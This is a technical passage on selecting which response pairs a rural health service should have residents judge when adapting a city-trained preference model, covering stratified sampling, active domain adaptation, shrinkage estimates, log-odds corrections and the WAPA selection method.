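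Confident errors also tend to occur in similar cases, which makes them easier to find. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) give the example of a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. It learns to go by colour, so it confidently labels every white dog a cat. Their method sorts the pool into groups with similar features and similar model confidence, then checks one randomly chosen case from each group before concentrating on any of them.

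The method works only if the recorded features separate the errors from everything else. Lakkaraju and colleagues point out that otherwise no method can beat a blind search. Grouping the district's pool by topic would scatter the errors about the ninety-minute drive among coughs, rashes and repeat prescriptions. If the service also recorded whether exactly one of the two replies sends the person to the clinic, it could group those errors together.

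Studies of image classifiers give another reason not to use uncertainty to choose the first batch. *Active Learning on a Budget* (2022) finds that typical examples help most when there are few labels and unusual ones when there are many. *Direct Acquisition Optimization for Low-Budget Active Learning* (2024) reports that almost every popular selection method failed to beat random choice with less than 1% of the pool labelled. The pilot covers 0.8% of the district's pool. The comparison is loose because those classifiers were learning a task from scratch, while the source model has already learned a good deal about health questions. But it has learned nothing yet about the district's disagreements with the cities.

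### Simple random, stratified and cluster-based draws

Suppose the pool contains 2,250 situations about symptoms, 1,500 about medicines, 1,000 about family and emotional matters, and 250 (5% of the pool) about farm injuries and chemicals. A stratified draw fixes in advance how many situations come from each topic, or stratum, and picks that number at random within each one.

| How the 40 are drawn | Symptoms | Medicines | Family | Farm |
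|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random (average) | 18 | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| Stratified, in proportion | 18 | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| Stratified, equal shares | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One from each of 40 clusters | varies | varies | varies | varies, possibly 0 |

The simple random draw takes no preparation, but 13% of such draws contain no farm situation and another 27% contain just one. Proportional strata guarantee two, which is still very few. If the source model mispredicts the majority preference on a fifth of the farm pairs, two situations have a 36% chance of including at least one of those errors, compared with about 90% for ten. Equal shares give the symptoms topic eight fewer situations, but at the same error rate its chance of including an error only falls from 98% to about 90%.

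If each topic gets an equal share of the pilot, the service has to weight the results to estimate anything about the whole pool. Each farm situation in the pilot represents 25 in the pool, and each symptom situation represents 225. Suppose the pilot finds errors on four of the ten farm pairs and on one of the ten pairs in every other topic. The raw error rate is 7 in 40, or 17.5%, but the weighted rate is 11.5%.

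A cluster-based draw doesn't need a list of topics. A program represents each situation as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and k-means clustering sorts the 5,000 embeddings into 40 groups of similar ones. The service then takes one situation from each group, which avoids near-duplicates and can turn up a topic that nobody thought to name. The number of farm situations drawn depends on how distinctive their embeddings are. Questions about sheep dip, baler injuries and tractor noise might form three clusters, or they might join larger ones about eyes, cuts and hearing. In survey statistics, "cluster sampling" instead means drawing whole groups, such as villages, and questioning people within them.

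If the program always picks the situation nearest the centre of a group, the others in that group can never be selected, and no weighting can make up for that. Picking at random within each group gives every situation a chance of being selected.

Equal shares look best for this pilot because the service already knows that farm questions matter and are rare. Within each topic, it could randomly draw five situations from the pairs on which the source model is confident and five from the rest, following the logic of Lakkaraju and colleagues' groups.

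### CLUE and active domain adaptation

Researchers in image recognition have studied a similar choice under the name active domain adaptation. A classifier trained on one style of image, such as photographs, has to work on another, such as sketches, and a person will label a limited number of the new images. Prabhu, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *Active Domain Adaptation via Clustering Uncertainty-weighted Embeddings*, proposed a method called CLUE, which later papers still use for comparison. Each round has four steps:

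1. Run every unlabelled image through the network, and record its embedding and the entropy of its prediction.
2. Sort the images into as many clusters as there are labels to spend in the round. The centre of each cluster is an average of its members' embeddings, weighted by their entropies.
3. Ask for a label on the image nearest each centre.
4. Retrain the network with the new labels.

The weights shift the choice towards uncertain cases. Imagine three situations in one cluster, at positions 0, 4 and 10 on a line, with predictions of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.5. An ordinary average puts the centre at 4.7, so the program picks the nearest situation, at 4. Weighting by entropy (0.29, 0.29 and 1 bit) moves the centre to 7.1, so the program picks the uncertain situation at 10.

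The table shows the percentage of new images that the retrained networks classified correctly. The first three columns come from Prabhu and colleagues, and the last comes from *Local Context-Aware Active Domain Adaptation* (Sun, Lu and Ling, 2022). CoreSet is designed only to spread the labels over the pool.

| Selection | DomainNet, four changes of style, 1,000 labels | House numbers to handwritten digits, 30 labels | Camera photos to shop pictures, 30 labels | Office-Home, twelve changes of style, 5% labelled |
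|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 39.5 | 77.7 | 54.3 | 69.6 |
| Entropy only | 38.1 | 65.8 | 51.2 | 72.7 |
| CoreSet | 38.4 | 71.6 | 53.9 | 69.3 |
| CLUE | 40.7 | 83.9 | 56.4 | 72.8 |

The columns with 30 labels are closest in size to the pilot. In both, entropy alone did worse than random selection, by 12 points on the digits. On Office-Home, where a larger share of the images was labelled, entropy beat random selection by three points and CLUE did about as well as entropy. CLUE beat random selection everywhere, though by only about a point on DomainNet.

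CLUE suits the pilot poorly because its weights pull the sample back towards predictions near 0.5. With equal weights, it becomes an ordinary cluster-based draw. Prabhu and colleagues tested the equal-weight version on one change of style, and it did clearly worse than weighting by entropy. But they measured accuracy after rounds of 500 labels, whereas the pilot is meant to find confident errors with 40 situations. The weighted version may suit the service better in later rounds.

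Later work mostly changed how methods measure uncertainty. Sun and colleagues score an image by how much its prediction conflicts with those for its nearest neighbours, and they cluster only the highest-scoring images. This reached 75.3% on Office-Home. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Dirichlet-based Uncertainty Calibration for Active Domain Adaptation*, observe that an ordinary network is overconfident on most images in a new style. Their network estimates the amount of evidence for each answer, which distinguishes a lack of evidence from evenly split evidence without an ensemble. They shortlist the images with the least evidence and then choose those with the most conflicting evidence. *Improving Category-Aware Active Domain Adaptation via Uncertainty-Guided Region Coverage* (2026) still combines uncertainty with coverage of the pool.

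None of these changes would help with the cough, because the source data contain plenty of evidence about it, nearly all favouring A. A recent method, *Certainty and Uncertainty Guided Active Domain Adaptation* (Safaei, VS and Patel, 2025), could make matters worse. It treats highly confident predictions as correct labels and adds them to the training data before selecting uncertain images. This improved results on images, but in the district it would label the cities' preference for video calls as the district's own.

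The results transfer poorly because the correct label for a dog is the same in a photograph and in a sketch, which makes the problem much more like the sheep dip than the cough. One label from a reliable person also settles what a picture shows, whereas a single answer on the cough in the district has about a one in three chance of coming from the minority. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) challenges active learning's usual assumption of a single true label and suggests that the truth may be a distribution over labels, though each annotator can normally give only one. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 ratings on each of 750 responses to open-ended prompts, and also found pairs of responses on which people divided almost evenly between the options.

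### Where the pool comes from

The pilot can only include situations that are in the pool it is drawn from. A developer could fill the pool with prompts from the source data (translated where necessary), logs of real questions, or prompts that residents write.

Source prompts are useful because city people have already judged them, so a different local answer on the same pair suggests a difference between the people rather than the questions. But they leave out whatever the source population never asks about, such as sheep dip. Some also make no sense in other places. When Zhang and colleagues had prompts translated for the five-country survey in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, they dropped a few for this reason, including one about getting a good score on the SAT, an American university entrance test.

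Logs show what people ask and how they phrase it. The district has none for the new assistant, though it might have records from a nurse phone line. Those records would leave out people who never call, and questions that callers stopped asking because nurses always told them to come to the clinic.

Residents can supply what the other sources lack, but they may hold back embarrassing questions, and those who write easily will write more. To fill a pool of 5,000, each of the sixty would have to write about 83 prompts. A mixed pool is more realistic, and recording each situation's source would let the service draw from all of them.

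Existing public data won't fill the gap. A language model wrote 1,146 of the prompts in Community Alignment, the dataset from the same project, under instructions that excluded physical and mental health, among other sensitive topics. Annotators also wrote their own prompts, but they had to know some English, so the dataset leaves out people who speak none.

### Responses that differ on what matters

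A judgment can reveal a value only if the candidate responses differ on it. Suppose both replies to the cough recommend an appointment this week, but one uses bullet points. Even if three hundred residents judged the pair, the service would learn only whether they prefer bullet points.

Language models tend to produce pairs like this. Zhang and colleagues measured this with 60 everyday prompts. For most prompts, they picked one reply at each end of a scale of values and a balanced one in between. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression. They added a language model's default reply as a fourth option and had 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India each choose their favourite for 20 of the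 prompts. Then 21 language models wrote their own replies to the same prompts, and GPT-4o judged which side of the balanced reply each one fell on. GPT-4o was right 80% to 91% of the time on replies whose position was known.

In English, nearly all the models scored as secular-rational and self-expressive. Only 41% of the human scores were at or above the models' lowest scores on both scales, so the models covered a narrow part of the human range. The other 59% of people didn't necessarily dislike what the models wrote, because the figure leaves out every choice of the default reply, which people picked 35% of the time in India and 61% in the United States. On these everyday prompts, the scales did little to separate one country from another. Most of the human variation was within countries, so the health service shouldn't expect sixty rural residents to agree with one another either.

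When a developer samples four replies independently from one model, the replies usually vary little. Averaged over the models, 15% of such sets contained a reply expressing traditional values and 30% contained one expressing survival values. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, did not reliably increase the variety.

To get more varied replies, Zhang and colleagues used negatively correlated sampling, in which including one type of reply in a set makes similar replies less likely. With a single instruction, they asked the model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values". Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values.

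They also tested whether the wider range helps a model learn. They took the prompts from PRISM, prepared three sets of candidate replies and had a GPT-4o judge label the reply that best fitted a given value. They trained models on these labels and had the same judge compare them with the untrained versions. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by Llama 3.1 8B trained with direct preference optimization, a common way of training on pairs.

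| Value to learn | One model, independent replies | 21 models, independent replies | One model, negatively correlated replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 48.9 | 56.3 | 81.2 |
| Survival | 50.9 | 61.6 | 80.8 |
| Secular-rational | 52.8 | 52.7 | 70.1 |
| Self-expression | 67.6 | 63.2 | 95.8 |

Zhang and colleagues summarise the change as a rise in win rates from close to chance to around 70–90% across all the training methods they tried, though the rates for secular-rational values were mostly 55% to 70%. The one exception to the gain, which they describe as universal, was for survival values when they only put examples in the 8B model's prompt. The win rate there was 42.8% with the new replies and 49.4% with replies from 21 models.

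This experiment is a simulation on PRISM prompts, with no human judges. Using the same judge for labelling and testing isolates the effect of the candidates, but it can't show that a real community would prefer the trained model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their case for the remedy is weaker than their case against independent sampling, because they tested the remedy on only two scales of values.

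Replies can vary a good deal in helpfulness or harmlessness and still all express the same values. This may explain why the result seems to conflict with *Random Is Hard to Beat*, whose tests scored helpfulness and harmlessness. In that paper, Oh and colleagues suggested that random selection did well because a model's fresh replies already offer enough variety.

Community Alignment, first published in July 2025, uses negatively correlated replies throughout. In the opening turn of each conversation, three of the four candidate replies were negatively correlated and the fourth was the model's default. After a second round of collection in autumn 2025, the dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so the dataset also shows how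 people disagree about the same replies.

The health service should also keep a default reply, since that is what the assistant would normally write. For the other replies, asking for "diverse values" is probably too vague to produce any that mention a long drive. The service could ask for medically sound replies that differ in whether the person travels, phones or waits. Some pairs should give the fuller explanation to the clinic visit and others to the phone call. The service should record both the recommended action and how full the explanation is, so that the model can learn their effects separately.

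It may still overlook something residents care about. In a smaller study before their survey, Zhang and colleagues invited people to describe the reply they wanted if none of the options suited them. The pilot could do the same, and the service could add what people write to the candidates in later rounds.

Software can help screen the pairs. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) sorted 500 pairs of replies into four bands by embedding similarity. But two replies with the same advice can have very different embeddings if one is a list and the other a paragraph, while "see the nurse today" and "phone the nurse today" have almost identical embeddings even though the advice differs. There are only 40 pairs, so a local nurse can read them all, check that both replies in each pair are safe and replace any pair in which the advice is the same.

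## Where pilot answers contradict the source model

After the pilot, the health service has three answers on each of 40 situations and source-model predictions for all 5,000. With 480 judgments left to collect, it has to work out which of the 40 predictions are really wrong and what those errors imply for the 4,960 situations nobody has judged.

### The part of the error that local answers can remove

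Let p be the share of people the source model expects to prefer reply A, and μ the share of the community that really does. The discrepancy is μ − p. To see what it costs, suppose a resident picked at random judges the pair, and count the answer Y as 1 for A and 0 for B. The squared error of the prediction, also known as the Brier loss, is (1 − p)² if the resident picks A and p² if the resident picks B. On average it is

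μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

Multiplying this out gives μ − 2μp + p². Adding and subtracting μ² then splits it into two parts:

expected squared error = (p − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)

The first part is the squared discrepancy. It falls to zero if the model predicts the community's share exactly, so it is the error that adaptation can remove. The second part comes from disagreement among residents. It doesn't contain p, so no model that makes one prediction for the whole community can reduce it.

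| Situation | p | μ | Removable error | Division | Total | Entropy of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video call | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Cough | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Sheep dip | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Telling the family | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The video call has the most removable error, 0.49, and the family question has none, yet ranking by entropy puts the video call last and the family question joint first. Ranking by total error is also unreliable, because the sheep dip and the family question tie at 0.25 even though local answers could improve only the sheep dip prediction.

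If the assistant only has to choose between two replies, a larger removable error isn't always worse. When p is 0.95 and μ is 0.65, the removable error is 0.09, but the model still chooses the right reply. When p is 0.55 and μ is 0.40, the error is only 0.02, but the model chooses the wrong one.

### What three answers can show

The service can't observe μ directly. It has only three residents' answers per situation, and these can contradict a correct prediction by chance. Suppose the source model correctly predicts a 0.8 probability of picking A in each of the 40 pilot situations. At least two of the three residents will still pick B in 10.4% of situations on average, or about four of the 40. There is also a 27% chance that all three will pick B in at least one situation.

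Shrinkage allows for this by pulling a small sample's result towards what was expected beforehand. The service can express its trust in a prediction as a number m of imaginary earlier judgments, split in the proportion the model predicts. For p = 0.8 and m = 10, that means eight for A and two for B, which statisticians write as a Beta(8, 2) prior. If k of n real residents then pick A, the new estimate is

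estimated share = (mp + k) / (m + n)

The source model predicted that a 0.80 share of residents would prefer A, but none of the three residents asked picked it. Shrinking the pilot result toward the prediction gives an estimate of 8/13, or about 0.62, which reduces the discrepancy from −0.80 to −0.18. The probability that most of the district prefers B has risen from 2% to 19%, which is a good reason to ask more residents but not yet enough to reverse the prediction.

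The estimate depends heavily on m. The same three answers would give 0.40 with m = 3 and 0.73 with m = 30. The pilot can help set m because several residents judged each situation. For each pair of residents who judged the same situation, the service multiplies their two errors, Y − p. If they answered independently, the expected product is the removable error, (μ − p)², with no contribution from division among residents. The average product over the pilot therefore estimates the average removable error. Under a Beta prior that average is p(1 − p)/(m + 1), so a result of 0.04 at p = 0.8 gives an estimate of m = 3. This estimate is rough because, even if every prediction were correct, the average over 40 situations would have a standard error of about 0.015, which is as large as the removable error that m = 10 implies.

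The estimate also depends on the shape of the prior. Under a Beta(8, 2) prior, moderate discrepancies are common and large ones are very rare. In the district, most predictions may instead be correct and a few badly wrong. Suppose the true share is 0.8 in 92% of situations, as predicted, and 0.3 in the other 8%. After a result of none in three, there is a 79% chance that the situation is one of the badly predicted ones, and the estimated share is 0.41, compared with 0.62 under the Beta prior.

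Under the same assumption, about six of the 40 pilot situations will show a majority against the source model. Two or three of these will be real errors in the source model, and nearly four will be due to chance. If the service selects the most striking contradictions, it will select the most extreme chance results along with the real errors. Among the chance results, the share of pilot answers favoring A will average 31%, but new answers to the same situations would average 80%.

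The remedy is to collect new answers on the situations that stood out and estimate the discrepancy from those answers alone. Three more judgments on each of the roughly six situations would require about 19 new judgments. On average, a majority of the new judgments would again contradict the model in two of the situations where the model is really wrong, but in only 0.4 of those where the original disagreement was due to chance.

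### Carrying a correction to situations nobody has judged

Even a perfect list of errors among 40 situations would be of little use if it applied only to those 40. To reach the rest of the pool, the service can fit a second, much smaller model that predicts the source model's error from the features of a situation. It adds a correction g(x) to the source model's log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which in a Bradley-Terry model is simply the score gap:

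corrected log-odds = r(x, A) − r(x, B) + g(x)

The correction works on log-odds so that the corrected share always stays between 0 and 1. Adding −0.53 directly to a predicted share of 0.3 would give a negative share. On the log-odds scale, the correction is about −2.6 for the cough and about −3.6 for the video call.

Suppose the service has recorded, as suggested for the pilot, whether exactly one of the two replies in a pair sends the person to the clinic. Ten pilot pairs fit this description, with 30 judgments between them. The source model predicts that 80% of residents will choose the clinic reply in each pair, but they choose it in only 12 of the 30 judgments. Going from 80% to 40% divides the odds by six, which is a shift of −1.8 in the log-odds, with a standard error of about 0.4. Three answers on one pair would be too few to establish a shift, but 30 answers on ten related pairs leave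 little doubt that residents favor the clinic reply less than the model predicts.

The service can now apply this shift to every unjudged pair in which only one reply recommends the clinic. The shift's sign has to depend on which reply recommends the clinic, so that swapping the labels A and B doesn't change the result.

| Source model's share for the clinic reply | Corrected share |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.28 |
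| 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.88 | 0.55 |
| 0.95 | 0.76 |

The correction lowers the cough pair from 0.88 to 0.55, but the district's true share is 0.35. An average shift can't reproduce an unusually strong local preference. The correction doesn't change the video call pair, because neither reply sends anyone to the clinic. To correct that pair, the service would need another feature, such as whether a reply depends on a good internet connection.

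A more flexible version needs no list of features, only the assumption that similar situations need similar corrections. Statisticians usually model this with a Gaussian process, which gives every situation an estimated correction and a margin of uncertainty. Suppose corrections typically vary by 1.5 either way, and one situation is known to need −2. If the correction for an unjudged situation has a correlation of 0.9 with the known one, its estimate is −1.8, give or take 0.65. If the correlation is only 0.2, the estimate is −0.4, give or take 1.47. Far from all pilot answers, the estimated correction returns to zero, so the model falls back on the source prediction, give or take 1.5.

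The service can next ask residents about cases where the estimated correction is large, or where it is unknown because the pilot contained nothing similar. When the correction is large, more answers guard against a chance result and show where the correction stops applying. For example, residents might resist a long drive for a cough but accept it for chest pain.

| Kind of pair | Estimated correction | Uncertainty |
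|---|---|---|
| Clinic or phone | −1.8 | 0.4 |
| Farm chemicals | −0.3 | 1.4 |
| Brief or full medicine advice | 0 | 0.3 |

Choosing pairs only by the size of the correction would keep selecting clinic pairs, while choosing only by uncertainty would select nothing but farm-chemical pairs. The service could give each group a fixed share of the next round and skip the medicine pairs for now. As answers come in, the clinic pairs should lose priority, because further judgments add little once a correction has been estimated precisely, however large it is.

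### Earlier versions of the correction model

Engineers have long used this structure for computer simulations. Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed a model that treats a physical measurement as the sum of the simulator's output, a discrepancy and random noise. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (2017) justifies modelling the discrepancy as a Gaussian process on the grounds that this suits functions that vary smoothly and requires fairly little computation. *Prediction-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Design of Physical Experiments Informed by Computer Models* (2026) uses the same model to choose physical experiments one after another, and *Active Learning of Model Discrepancy with Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025) applies active learning to the discrepancy itself.

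*Robust Experimental Designs for Model Calibration* (2020) supports splitting the budget. One design placed all 16 runs where they would be most informative if the simulator was correct. A mixed design placed six runs that way and chose the rest to allow for a possible discrepancy between the simulator and reality. A third design ignored the simulator. On 646 test points, the first design had the smallest error when there was no discrepancy. When a randomly generated discrepancy was added, the first design's relative performance dropped drastically and the mixed design did best. Choosing pairs only by the source model's own uncertainty resembles the first design.

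In transfer learning, which reuses a model from one task on another, researchers call the correction an offset. *Fixed-Gaussian Spectral Algorithms* (2025) defines offset transfer as modelling the target function as the source function plus a second function for the difference. Wang, Huang and Schneider (2014), in *Active Transfer Learning under Model Shift*, combined transfer with active learning on the assumption that the change between tasks is smooth, and tested it on synthetic functions and on predicting vineyard yields from pictures of grapes. *Transfer learning for causal forest* (2026) sets out the offset algorithm from their work:

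1. Fit a model to the source data.
2. Subtract its predictions from the few labels in the new setting.
3. Fit a second model to those differences.
4. Use it to shift the source labels, and train a final model on the shifted source data together with the new labels.

Source labels in a preference model are choices between A and B, which can't naturally be shifted by a fraction, so correcting the log-odds is more practical.

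A correction also has to be simpler than the task it replaces. *Adaptive Defective Area Identification in Material Surface* (2023) fits a Gaussian process to the difference between two sets of measurements and actively chooses new ones. It notes that a change in overall level or scale can break the assumption that the two sets are similar, so it rescales the old measurements first. A preference model may need the same step. If city people give lopsided answers and the district is more evenly split on everything, halving every score gap would turn a probability of 0.88 into 0.73. Without rescaling, g(x) would have to learn a separate correction for each kind of situation.

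*Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics paper, comes closer to preference models. It adds a learned residual to a prior reward and fits the residual to preferences with the Bradley-Terry formula. The residual network also receives the prior reward as an input, so it can learn that the prior is wrong mainly when the prior reward is high.

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents the closest match in form, a method called Bridge for language models that act as judges. Bridge rescales the log-odds of the judge's verdict and adds a weighted sum of features such as length or sentiment. It fits the scale and the weights by logistic regression on a small set of human labels. In tests with six judges and two benchmarks, the corrected judgments agreed better with human ratings, and rescaling alone also helped.

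Bridge also provides confidence intervals and significance tests for each feature, with an adjustment for testing many features at once. The health service would need that adjustment, because if it tested 20 features and none mattered, an average of one would still appear significant at the 5% level. The interval formulas hold for large samples, so with 120 judgments the intervals are approximate at best.

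Bridge corrects a language model towards human annotators in general, and does not choose which examples to label. Apparently no one has published a test that fits such a correction to a preference model moved to a new community and uses it to choose the next questions. The case for using g(x) in the district therefore rests on its record in other fields and on the arithmetic above.

### Other models as a stand-in for the community

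Asking about confident errors is very efficient if they can be identified before labelling. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which trained a reward model to check mathematical reasoning, used known final answers to identify them. A small selector model scored 1,000 solutions per problem, and 80% of the solutions sent for labelling were the wrong-answer solutions it rated most convincing. This was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling solutions chosen uniformly.

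Preferences have no answer key. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, use the predictions of other language models instead. Their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition or WAPA, asks three large reference models (Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) to predict each choice. The average of their predictions, q, takes the place of the unknown μ in the expected squared error:

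score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Here p comes from a much smaller base model, Qwen3-4B. A comparison scores highly if the larger models contradict a confident prediction by the small one.

WAPA predicts individuals rather than a community. Each item it can select is one persona (a person described by a written profile) judging one pair of replies. Labeling an item reveals that persona's choice, which removes the whole error on the item, including the q(1 − q) part. In the district, one resident's answer on the family question leaves the next resident's answer as uncertain as before. To find where the source model is wrong about the district, the service should use (p − q)² alone. In Ding and colleagues' tests, dropping q(1 − q) changed the average result by at most 0.07 percentage points, while using only q(1 − q) lowered it by 2.3 to 2.7 points.

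WAPA works as follows:

1. Estimate each persona's utility, which is 1 minus the average expected squared error on that persona's unlabelled comparisons.
2. Calculate how much each possible label would raise overall welfare, a weighted combination of all the personas' utilities.
3. Select the label with the largest gain and update that persona's utility.
4. Repeat until the budget is gone, then collect all the labels.

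Ding and colleagues prove that this greedy procedure gives the highest possible welfare for the budget, but only as the reference models estimate welfare. The method chooses the whole batch before seeing any answers, so a pilot would be an addition to WAPA.

### What WAPA achieved

The main tests used Roleplay, a collection of synthetic personas whose preferences come from a language model. Four regional sets each had 67 to 77 personas and more than 600 comparisons per persona. A second test used OpinionQA, which contains real Americans' answers to opinion surveys. All the tests were simulations in which the program revealed a stored answer whenever a method requested it.

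The table gives each method's utility, in percent, when it could label 20% of the comparisons. The figures are averages over the four Roleplay sets and over four regions of the United States, with everybody weighted equally.

| Selection | Roleplay, all personas | Roleplay, worst-predicted tenth | OpinionQA, all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 81.6 | 77.5 | 43.3 |
| Random | 85.3 | 82.0 | 54.7 |
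| Entropy | 86.5 | 82.2 | 54.1 |
| Disagreement among references | 87.1 | 83.6 | 55.5 |
| WAPA | 90.1 | 87.4 | 59.0 |
| Chosen with the answers known | 96.6 | 94.3 | 63.3 |

Labelled comparisons count as free of error, so these figures show how much error the chosen labels covered before any model learned from them. Labelling a random fifth of the comparisons covers about a fifth of the error. On Roleplay, entropy covered 27% and WAPA 46%. Picking the pairs on which a trained model was most certain did worse than random selection, leaving 82.6% of the error uncovered. A model's confidence is a sign of error only when something else contradicts it.

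The OpinionQA column has the advantage of real answers, but the base model performed remarkably poorly there. It scored 43.3%, and WAPA's labels raised this only to 59.0%. The questions had three to five options, and giving every option the same probability would have scored at least 60% without any labels. Many of the errors WAPA found may have come from a small model's severe overconfidence, which a developer could reduce by rescaling its predictions before collecting any labels.

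Ding and colleagues then trained the base model on each Roleplay set, using the selected labels and the model's own predictions for the remaining 80%. They tested how well it predicted new choices for the same personas and for personas it had never seen. They measured each method against the improvement from training on all the true labels instead of none. With a fifth of the labels, WAPA achieved 75% to 86% of that improvement, compared with 40% to 49% for entropy. These figures and the table below come from a version that gave extra weight to some personas.

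The percentages are large because the full improvement was small. For Qwen3-4B, the full improvement was 1.4 to 1.9 points, of which WAPA gained 1.1 to 1.5. WAPA's lead over random selection was 0.5 to 0.8 points. The table shows results for the Africa set on personas seen in training, with Llama 3.1 8B as a second base model.

| Labels used in training | Qwen utility | Qwen accuracy | Llama utility | Llama accuracy |
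|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.36 | 75.20 | 80.00 | 69.10 |
| Random 20% | 84.07 | 76.24 | 81.48 | 72.20 |
| Entropy 20% | 84.09 | 76.70 | 81.55 | 73.06 |
| WAPA 20% | 84.77 | 77.64 | 81.84 | 74.76 |
| All | 85.01 | 77.81 | 86.07 | 79.72 |

On Llama, the full labels brought a gain of about six points, and WAPA achieved only 28% to 33% of that gain across the two regions tested. It still had the highest utility of the methods with a 20% budget. Its advantage over random selection therefore seems fairly consistent, but the 75% to 86% figure depends on the base model having little left to learn. A 20% budget for the Africa set is also 9,424 labels, nearly 16 times the 600 that the district's health service can afford.

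In a small human evaluation, 13 raters ranked replies by how well they suited a persona's profile. WAPA's average rank was 2.30, compared with 2.75 for random selection, 2.65 for entropy and 2.31 for training on all the labels. But the raters ranked the model trained on all the labels first in 38% of cases, compared with 27% for WAPA. The personas were invented, and the 96 persona and prompt combinations were a selected sample.

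### Giving some people more weight

If every persona counts equally, WAPA goes wherever it expects to remove the most error, even if that leaves some people badly predicted. Two settings change this. The group weight γ says how much more an improvement counts for members of a chosen group. The parameter ρ says how strongly to favour people whose preferences the data currently represent poorly. Approximately, the value of one more label is

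gain ≈ (score / M) × w × (U + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

M is the number of comparisons per persona, U is the persona's estimated utility, and w is proportional to γ for members of the group and to 1 for everyone else. When ρ = 1, the last factor is always 1, so current utility has no effect.

Suppose the health service sets γ to 2 for the six residents who live furthest from the clinic, and sets ρ to −5. One of them has a utility of 0.9, a resident in the village has 0.8, and their next comparisons have the same score. The villager's lower utility makes their label count 1.56 times as much as it otherwise would, but the group weight doubles the value of the distant resident's label, so the distant resident's label comes first. After a few more labels, the distant resident's utility will have risen, and the villager may move ahead.

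In the Roleplay tests, the chosen group was a random tenth of the personas. With ρ at 1, raising γ from 1 to 2 put over a third of the budget on that group and raised its utility by 9 to 10 points, but utility fell both on average and for the worst-predicted tenth. Lowering ρ to −5 then raised the average by 0.4 to 0.6 points and the worst-predicted tenth by 1.2 to 1.5, but lowered the group's utility. Compared with equal weights and ρ = 1, setting γ to 2 and ρ to −5 raised the group's utility by 3.7 to 4.1 points and lowered the average by only 0.1 to 0.2.

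Those gains were in the labels collected, and they almost disappeared after training. Across four combinations of γ and ρ on two regional sets, no measure of utility for the training personas varied by more than 0.13 points. With ρ at 1, doubling the group's weight lowered the model's utility for that group by 0.1 points on both sets. One trained model served everybody, so extra labels from a few people may have done little to change its predictions for those people. Giving distant residents a larger share of the questions doesn't guarantee better predictions for them, so if the health service wants that improvement, it will have to test for it directly.

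### How far to trust the stand-in

WAPA can find the source model's error on the video call only if the reference models don't share it. If they predict 0.6 where the source model predicts 0.9, the score is 0.33, higher than the family question's 0.25. If they also predict 0.9, the score drops to 0.09. Using three reference models doesn't help if they all share the error, and they might, because large language models are trained on much of the same text and may not have learned how people behave in a district with poor broadband.

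The tests don't rule this out. On Roleplay, language models predicted preferences that a language model had written, so they may have shared assumptions that real residents don't. The reference models also received a full profile of every persona, which the district doesn't have for its residents. Elle's results on telling reward models whose view to take give little reason to expect a one-line description to help much. WAPA kept its advantage when Ding and colleagues removed any one or two of the three references, so the advantage didn't depend on a single model, but this result doesn't show what happens when all three are wrong together.

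The references were also better than the base model. On Roleplay, replacing the base model's predictions with theirs raised average utility from 81.6% to 85.1% without any labels, almost as much as labelling a random fifth of the comparisons. When every method used the references' predictions for its unlabelled comparisons, WAPA's lead over random selection shrank from 4.8 points to 1.6, and its lead over selection by disagreement among the references shrank from 3.0 to 0.4. A developer with access to better models should first consider using them as the source model.

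Answers from real people could weaken the advantage further. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested active selection on simulated control tasks, mostly with artificial labels. When crowd workers supplied the labels, no method learned well, and no active version beat its random counterpart. The tasks have little in common with health advice, but the result shows that a selection rule can lose its benefit when the answers come from several people with different habits.

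Ding and colleagues also tried a correction somewhat like g(x). After collecting the labels, they smoothed the base model's predictions over similar personas and tested a further adjustment based on the model's errors on labelled comparisons. A selection procedure chose the adjustment's weight from eight values between 0 and 1, and it chose 0 in all eight conditions. Smoothing alone reduced the squared error on unlabelled comparisons by 11% to 12%, but changed the trained model's average utility by less than 0.1 points. The district should therefore be cautious about g(x), though this was not a close test of it. The adjustment carried errors from one persona to another on the same question, whereas g(x) carries them from one question to another within a community. WAPA had also picked the labelled comparisons because the base model's predictions for them looked wrong, so the errors on them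 were a poor indication of the errors on the rest.

The health service can check the stand-in using the 120 real answers it already has. It runs the reference models on the 40 pilot situations and compares their average squared error with the source model's. Disagreement among residents adds the same amount to both averages, so the difference between them estimates the difference in removable error. If the video call is in the pilot and the reference models predict 0.6, their expected squared error is 0.32 and the source model's is 0.65. The difference of 0.33 equals the difference in removable error, 0.49 − 0.16.

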